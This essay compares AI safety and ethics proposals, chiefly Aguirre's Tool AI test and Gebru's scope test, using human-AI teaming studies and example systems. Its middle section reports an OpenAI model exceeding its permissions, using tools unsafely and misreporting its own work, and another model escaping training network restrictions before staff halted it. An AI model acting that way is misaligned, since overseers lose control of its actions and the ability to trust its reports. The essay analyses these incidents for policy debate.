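*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 laboratory experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person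 or the AI (g = −0.23).

Whether people and AI do better together depends largely on which is better at the task alone. In one study described by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. For pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well also know when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

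Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies, and found much the same pattern. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53, from 420 papers), and the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people, as was giving the person and the AI different parts of the job. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

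These averages support giving people AI advice more than they support Green's pessimism, since the realistic alternative in a court or hospital is often a person working alone. They give less support to the hope that a person making the final decision will correct the machine. As AI improves at more tasks, more of them will resemble the hotel reviews, where the person's final decision made the result worse. The machine's mistakes will also be rarer and probably harder for its overseer to spot.

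### What a safety author can reply

A safety author can accept nearly all of this and still want a person at the last step. Bengio and Aguirre fear an event after which nobody can correct the machine. When Epic's model performed badly, researchers could prove it, the company could replace it, and hospitals could switch it off, though these remedies were slow and imperfect. A biased score is a serious wrong, but it doesn't show that people can safely do without an off switch.

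Average accuracy is also the wrong measure of a safeguard against rare disasters. Suppose that human review lowers accuracy from 73% to 69%, as with the hotel reviews, which adds 40,000 ordinary mistakes in a million decisions. If one decision in a million would be disastrous and the reviewer stops half of the disasters, the review is worth having when a disaster is worse than 80,000 ordinary mistakes. Launching nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm is easily that bad, while missing a fake hotel review is not. An experiment with a few hundred routine questions would count the reviewer's mistakes but almost never include a disaster.

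The reply's weak point is its assumption that the person will recognise the disaster in time. Automation bias gives a reason to doubt this, and someone who has approved 10,000 harmless actions in a row is likely to examine the next one less carefully. Researchers could plant a few dangerous actions among thousands of routine ones and count how many the overseers stop, but this test would not cover a system that could make a dangerous plan look routine. Aguirre asks for experiments on human oversight as well as a numerical guarantee, so a safety author has good reason to share Green's demand for evidence before adoption.

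The word "irreversible" also covers different losses. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left families with enormous debts. The government eventually resigned and the country recovered, but families that lost their homes or years of their lives did not simply return to where they had been. The safety argument gives priority to losses from which humanity as a whole cannot recover. An ethics author can agree that those would be worse and still refuse to treat all smaller losses as faults that somebody will fix later.

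### Two meanings of "scope"

Gebru uses "well-scoped" to mean that a system's developers have defined what it is for. In computer security, scope means what a program or tester has permission to do. If a program built only to book trains buys a €120 ticket when its user has set a limit of €50, it has stayed within its task but exceeded its permissions. A general assistant may have no particular task but strict permissions, such as to read only one folder and send nothing.

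OpenAI used the security meaning when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its programming product Codex, for complex work with less human help, but confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

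Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission or relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. The model also misreported what it had and had not done more often than the previous model. These claims all come from OpenAI, which first gave them to The Wall Street Journal, and the news reports do not include failure rates.

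OpenAI meant Astra for almost any work that people do on a computer, so by Gebru's standard it had no scope to exceed. OpenAI could still test whether Astra kept to stated limits, much as it had tested Operator for hijacking. Passing such a test would be little evidence that Astra did any particular job well, or that anyone should use AI for that job.

Permissions can be vague too. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a broken website probably expects it to edit files, may or may not want it to install new software, and would strongly object to it using a colleague's password. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Astra had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to train a model that pushes through obstacles and also stays within its permitted scope.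 A model trained to push through obstacles can treat an access restriction like a technical fault, because both prevent it from finishing the task. A developer can make the agent ask for permission more often, but the user may then stop reading the requests.

The false reports are perhaps more worrying than the missing requests. A manager who does not approve every step can still keep control by reviewing the work afterwards and withdrawing permission if something is wrong, but not if the agent's report leaves out what it did. The remedy is to keep independent records of the agent's actions, which is close to Mitchell and colleagues' call for ways to verify that agents stay within the limits people set.

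Shelving the model was also a form of human control, and a more promising one than having a person click "approve". OpenAI acted on test results before releasing the system to customers, as Green wants government agencies to do. Unlike Green's agencies, it judged its own evidence and did not need anyone else's consent. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* noted that OpenAI gave no new release date. Digital Trends reported that the company would look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6.

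On 20 September, eight days before the announcement, another OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline during training exploited a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. Although the people in charge had the authority to stop the training run, they took about another two and a half hours to do so. OpenAI then halted other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better precautions.

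## Which systems pass each test

Aguirre's definition of Tool AI by exclusion leaves out only machines that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. A well-scoped system has to meet several conditions together. Written as rules, the two proposals look like this:

```
tool test:   the system is weak, or narrow, or passive

scope test:  the system has a defined task
             and stated operating conditions and users
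             and curated data
             and an acceptable purpose
```

These rules are a simplified reconstruction, and no author has published them in this form. For example, they omit Aguirre's view that people should have more control over a system the more capable it is. The scope test combines Gebru and Torres's defined tasks, Khlaaf's operating conditions, and Gebru's remarks about data and surveillance. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would probably not adopt this test as a single standard, because they want researchers to pursue many goals by many approaches.

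In Aguirre's proposed liability law, "weak" is roughly the opposite of strong intelligence, and "passive" is roughly the opposite of strong autonomy. Developers design and train a narrow system specifically for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.

This definition of "narrow" is close to Gebru's defined task. But a system passes Aguirre's test if it is narrow, weak or passive, whereas Gebru requires even a weak or passive system to have a defined task and to meet several other requirements.

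### The eight combinations again

Systems with any of the four combinations of Aguirre's properties that include generality fail the scope test because they have no defined task, whether or not they act on their own. The table also includes Karnofsky's older definition, under which a tool reports its answer and never carries it out. "Expert" means at or above the level of human experts.

| Kind of system | Tool test (Aguirre) | Tool test (Karnofsky) | Scope test |
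|---|---|---|---|
| narrow, passive, weak | passes | passes | depends |
| narrow, passive, expert (AlphaFold) | passes | passes | depends |
| narrow, autonomous, weak (auction program) | passes | fails | depends |
| narrow, autonomous, expert (self-driving car) | passes | fails | depends |
| general, passive, weak (small language model) | passes | passes | fails |
| general, autonomous, weak (limited personal assistant) | passes | fails | fails |
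| general, passive, expert (expert oracle) | passes | passes | fails |
| general, autonomous, expert (full AGI) | fails | fails | fails |

Under Aguirre's definition, full AGI fails both tests, while the small language model, the limited personal assistant and the expert oracle get clearly different results from the two tests. The four narrow combinations pass the tool test, but they pass the scope test only if they also meet its conditions on users, data and purpose. An auction program would fail the scope test if its owner built it to fix prices with rival bidders, even if it did so well.

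The tool AI test has much less in common with the scope test under Karnofsky's definition, which depends entirely on whether the program acts. An auction program can pass the scope test even though it acts, and a language model cannot pass it even if it only answers questions.

### Does passing one test guarantee passing the other?

A small language model passes Aguirre's test but fails the scope test, so a tool in his sense is not necessarily well scoped. A well-scoped system that is not a tool is harder to find, because a system with one defined task would normally be narrow, and a narrow system cannot have all three of Aguirre's properties.

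The two tests can give different results for a narrow product that contains a general model. Suppose a hospital licenses a full AGI and uses it only to schedule appointments for a scanner. The hospital could define the task, name the users and test the schedules, and the developer might have chosen and documented all the training data. Khlaaf would assess this application separately from the model's other possible uses, so the scheduler could pass the scope test by her method. But it fails the tool test because the AGI inside it is neither weak nor passive. It also isn't narrow in Aguirre's sense, because nobody designed and trained the model only for scheduling. Gebru would probably reject it too, because she objects to building the giant model at all.

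Aguirre's proposed laws would also ban any model whose training takes more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, even a well-scoped one. By his estimates, that is about five million times the computation AlphaFold needed, so the ban would rarely affect narrow systems.

The other definitions of Tool AI have more ordinary counterexamples. A self-driving car can be well scoped, but it is not a tool under Karnofsky's definition because it acts. AlphaFold can also be well scoped, but it does not fit the stricter definition in Aguirre's table of AI types, which requires a general-purpose component. That component would normally have learned from data collected in bulk, so a system that fits this definition will usually fail the scope test. Aguirre's examples also include "narrow and controllable agents", which can pass the scope test but don't match the definition beside them.

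### Eleven systems

The next table applies Aguirre's definition by exclusion and the scope test to particular systems. "Stated" means that Aguirre (in the tool column) or Gebru, alone or with Torres (in the scope column), has classified, approved of or objected to the system or its type in print. "Inferred" means the verdict comes from applying the rules above, and these authors might disagree with it.

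| System | Tool test | Scope test |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | passes (stated): narrow and passive | passes (inferred): laboratories can check its answers |
| Te Hiku's Māori speech recogniser | passes (stated for speech recognition in general): narrow and passive | passes (stated): one task, and recordings given for that purpose |
| Whisper in a clinic | passes (inferred): a few related tasks, and a doctor acts on the result | fails (stated): one model for several jobs, with data collected in bulk |
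| Passive general chatbot | passes (stated for GPT-4): passive and below expert level | fails (stated for ChatGPT): no defined task |
| Scientist AI | passes, with major efforts to manage it (inferred): passive | fails (inferred): accepts questions on any subject |
| Self-driving car | passes, with major efforts to manage it (stated): narrow | can pass (inferred): its developer can state where and when it may drive |
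| Face recognition for surveillance | passes (inferred): narrow and passive | fails (stated): unacceptable purpose |
| Hospital risk score | passes (inferred): narrow and passive | depends on local testing and on how staff use it (inferred) |
| Narrow virology model | passes, but probably under stricter rules (stated) | depends on its users and purpose (inferred) |
| General coding agent of 2026 | probably fails (inferred): may have all three properties | fails (inferred): no single task, and data collected in bulk |
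| Superhuman autonomous generalist | fails (stated): has all three properties | fails (stated): nobody can test it for safety |

The tests agree on five of the eleven systems, but the reasons for each verdict are more informative than that count. The systems were chosen as instructive cases, not as a sample of the AI that people use, so the proportion means nothing outside this table. Adding ten spam filters that pass both tests would raise the agreement to 15 out of 21, or 71%, while adding ten passive chatbots would lower it to 24%.

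### AlphaFold and the self-driving car

AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. Laboratories can determine the shape by experiment, so people know what a correct answer would be. The organisers of CASP, a competition that began in 1994, give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In the 2020 round, the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of about 92 out of 100, and its predictions were roughly as accurate as many experiments.

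AlphaFold's training data also fit the scope test. DeepMind trained it mainly on the Protein Data Bank. Biologists have contributed to this public archive since 1971, and its staff check the entries. DeepMind also added some of AlphaFold's most confident predictions to the training data, much as Te Hiku added synthetic speech.

AlphaFold has operating conditions too. According to the public database of its predictions, nobody has validated the program for predicting the effects of mutations. The same program therefore passes the scope test when a biologist uses a predicted protein shape to plan an experiment, but fails it when a doctor uses one to decide whether a patient's mutation is harmful.

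The industry standard for self-driving cars separates well-scoped systems from poorly scoped ones. A "Level 4" car drives itself only under stated conditions, such as on certain streets of one city. A "Level 5" car can drive anywhere a human could. Aguirre treats autonomous vehicles as narrow without distinguishing these levels, so both would pass his test. The Level 5 car would have more trouble with the scope test, because testers could not draw up a manageable list of situations to try.

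Even a Level 4 car can encounter situations that its developer did not foresee. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise. The taxi, which was driving in the city it was meant for, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, because its software had misclassified the collision.

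The accident also helps explain why Aguirre is less worried about autonomous cars than about autonomous generalists. Investigators could establish what had happened, and people could still stop the cars. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars within the month, although that did not help the injured woman.

### When purpose and users decide

Face recognition fails the scope test because of what people use it for. Aguirre addresses such uses separately from his tool test, while the scope test assesses a system and its use together. He warns that some automation is likely to violate moral or legal principles, such as in life-and-death decisions and judicial matters, and he proposes applying and extending existing law. A police force could therefore use a system that passes his tool test and still break a law he supports.

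A hospital risk score is hard to classify because a simple and well-documented program can still be a bad one. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, most tools that predict crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment use decades-old statistics and a fairly small number of hand-picked factors. The paper attributes the slow adoption of newer methods largely to safety, because people can't easily anticipate every condition in which a complex model will run. By that standard, most risk scores come closer to passing the scope test than a chatbot does. But a sepsis score may work well in one hospital and poorly in the next, so it would need to be judged separately at each hospital.

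The virology model shows an advantage of naming the users. Suppose the model predicts which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine. A vaccine laboratory could use it to prepare for new variants, and an attacker could use it to choose a variant. The model could pass the scope test if its developer restricted it to approved laboratories, but not if the developer published it for anyone to download. Aguirre reaches a similar result by making an exception to his scheme, and he also wants strong restrictions on which powerful systems developers may release to the public. But the scope test depends on the developer or a regulator recognising the danger when they choose the users.

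### Chatbots that could become agents

Aguirre classified GPT-4 as strong in generality but not in autonomy or intelligence. He gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model announced in December 2024, as an example of strong intelligence. He also wrote that o3 with tools and a scaffold might already be "partial" AGI, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. He uses that term for a general system that matches experts at most tasks but has limited autonomy.

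The coding agents of 2026 have much more autonomy, as METR's time horizons suggest. Many ask permission before they run a command, but users can usually turn these requests off, and Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it autonomous. A general agent of this kind therefore seems to have all three properties. This is uncertain because he requires expert performance over a broad range of tasks, and METR's tests mostly concern software.

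By the same reasoning, a chatbot's model may fail Aguirre's test if customers can easily connect it to a program that carries out its suggestions, even when a particular customer only asks it questions. A chatbot that counted as a tool in 2023 can therefore have a 2026 successor with the same interface that does not. As models improve, the tool test may reject more of the general systems that have always failed the scope test.

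*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that expert systems will stay passive. It says developers could in theory separate superhuman ability from agency, and mentions Bengio's predictors as one way. But it predicts that the systems with the most impact will combine the two. Like Gwern's, this is a forecast about what people will build. It suggests that passive expert oracles, one of the clearest cases where the two tests disagree, could become rare, though it doesn't show that Bengio's design would fail.

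Among ethics authors, Mitchell and colleagues object most directly to coding agents. People write an agent's guardrails for a limited set of situations, but the agent can keep creating processes outside that set. They add that an agent might build a process that overrides a guardrail. A developer could limit this danger by restricting the agent to one programming job in a sealed environment. That would also bring the agent closer to having a defined task, though its training data would still be a problem.

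### Agreement on what to forbid

Safety and ethics authors come closer to agreeing on what developers should not build than on what they should build or why, because a superhuman, autonomous, general-purpose system fails both tests and authors on each side have rejected it in print.

Even here, their agreement depends on what they mean by AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating what they criticise as more uniform than it is. Globaia quotes two different definitions. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss requires a computer system to match the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated human. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, describe a universal algorithm "for learning and acting in any environment". A brilliant machine that only answered questions could satisfy Voss's definition but would have trouble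 satisfying the textbook's. Someone who wants to stop AGI would have to say which kind of machine they mean.

The proposals also differ in what forbidding AGI would involve. Aguirre wants legal limits, checked partly by hardware in the chips. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on something else. Blili-Hamelin, interviewed by Hendrix in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025), did not go as far, and said many accounts of AGI had turned out to be surprisingly thoughtful. A researcher could accept that AGI should not be the field's main goal and still oppose a law against building it.

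### Agreement on what to build

Both camps like systems that help experts without replacing them. Aguirre writes that progress in nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist, because "we have those", and that medical researchers and chemists should get powerful tools. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that people who want to improve radiology should gather suitable data and choose a specific problem. She thinks claiming to build "a superhuman doctor" makes no sense. In the interview with Hendrix, Mitchell gave the example of a former employer that made technology to help people who need assistance, a goal unrelated to AGI.

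AlphaFold, tumour detection and assistive technology would probably satisfy everyone, if their developers tested them properly. The disagreement starts with the general systems that Aguirre would also welcome. He would like everyone to have a loyal AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user's interests before those of the company that provides it. He also imagines people being able to "talk to a city" through an AI that combines the views and needs of millions of residents.

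Such a system would fail the scope test because a city's residents could ask it about housing, schools or their neighbours' opinions of a new road, and nobody could list the right answers in advance. Some ethics authors may also object to its purpose. Eryk Salvaggio, a co-author of Blili-Hamelin's paper, told Hendrix that people should not treat democracy as a problem for AI to solve, because arguing is part of its purpose. Aguirre does not want to end the argument either, since he hopes that AI would help groups that disagree to understand each other. But a council could easily use the system's summary in place of a public meeting.

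Aguirre's views on data are closer to those in the ethics proposals than his definition of Tool AI suggests. He supports "data dignity", under which companies would pay people whose writing and other work they use for training. Azunre makes a similar demand for his volunteers. Aguirre, though, sees payment as a way to spread the wealth that AI creates. A system can meet his definition of Tool AI even if its developer pays nobody for data. Paying everyone would not necessarily meet Te Hiku's standard either, because the tribes want to decide how others use their recordings.

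The safety and ethics proposals also partly agree on smaller models. Aguirre expects limits on computing power to push companies towards smaller, more specialised systems, and Gebru wants developers to use fewer resources. But his limit on training is about 50 times the computation used to train GPT-4, so it would allow every chatbot that was on sale when he proposed it. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that she does not want a cheaper ChatGPT, and asked why people need chatbots at all. She was pleased that the Chinese company DeepSeek had innovated with limited resources, but disappointed that it had made another large language model.

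### Agreement on reasons

The two sides' reasons for wanting tools overlap most on testing. According to *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a forum post by a full-time AGI safety researcher, engineers building a product that must not fail need to know what it should do in every situation that matters, and which loads, temperatures and attackers it will face. They also need to understand how it works well enough to predict that it will succeed. This is very close to Khlaaf's approach.

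The post says that in one sense none of this applies to AGI. It gives the example of an owner who wants $250 billion and tells an AGI to do what Jeff Bezos did, which was to found and run an innovative company. Nobody could specify in advance every situation such a company would face. Gebru and Torres would agree, and they see this as a reason not to build AGI, while many safety researchers see it as a reason to develop new methods of making AGI safe.

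The difference in reasons would matter most if one side's problem were solved. If engineers proved that an AGI would always obey its operators, Aguirre would worry much less about losing control of it, though he would still worry about who operated it. Gebru would still object that the system had no defined task and had learned from other people's data. Perfect documentation and generous pay for data would do little to reassure Aguirre about an AGI that nobody could switch off.

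Some authors argue that the two fields still have a common purpose. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes Weidinger and colleagues' view that both belong to a larger discipline of safety engineering, which studies technology together with the people and institutions around it. It also criticises researchers who define AI safety only by catastrophes from AGI, because this marginalises bias, privacy and environmental harm. If "safety" includes all of these, Gebru's objections are safety objections too. This broader definition makes it easier for the two groups to work together, but they could still disagree about whether a passive chatbot is acceptable.

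Others reject the idea of a common purpose. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna advises readers who hear about the promise or threat of AGI to consider which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up. On this view, Aguirre's warnings serve the same purpose as the companies' advertising. Like DAIR's charge of evasion, this suspicion is more plausible when applied to a company building AGI than to Aguirre.

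Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, make the broader claim that safety and ethics researchers share a basic criticism of unconstrained AI development. Part of their evidence is the support for a moratorium in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. But Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", publicly criticised the letter within days. They supported some of its recommendations, such as labelling AI-generated content, but objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harm that companies were already doing.

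Roytburg and Miller also cite the founding of two laboratories, DAIR and Safe Superintelligence. Both reject the way the largest companies work, which is good evidence that they have a common opponent. But Safe Superintelligence exists to build superintelligence, and DAIR's founder thinks nobody should attempt it, so the example is poor evidence of a common plan.

However, in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, they found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same camp. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%, so contact between the camps depends heavily on a few people. They classified papers partly by keywords, so some papers may be in the wrong camp, and people who never write together may still support the same policy. But groups that rarely work together have fewer chances to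 notice when they use the same word to mean different things.

Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep the camps apart. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers say that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to carry out. The complaint about vagueness partly applies to the requirement of an acceptable purpose, which no test can settle. It hardly applies to the requirement of a defined task, since an engineer can already measure a speech recogniser's word error rate. Aguirre's guarantee of control, by contrast, still depends on proofs that nobody knows how to write for a large model.
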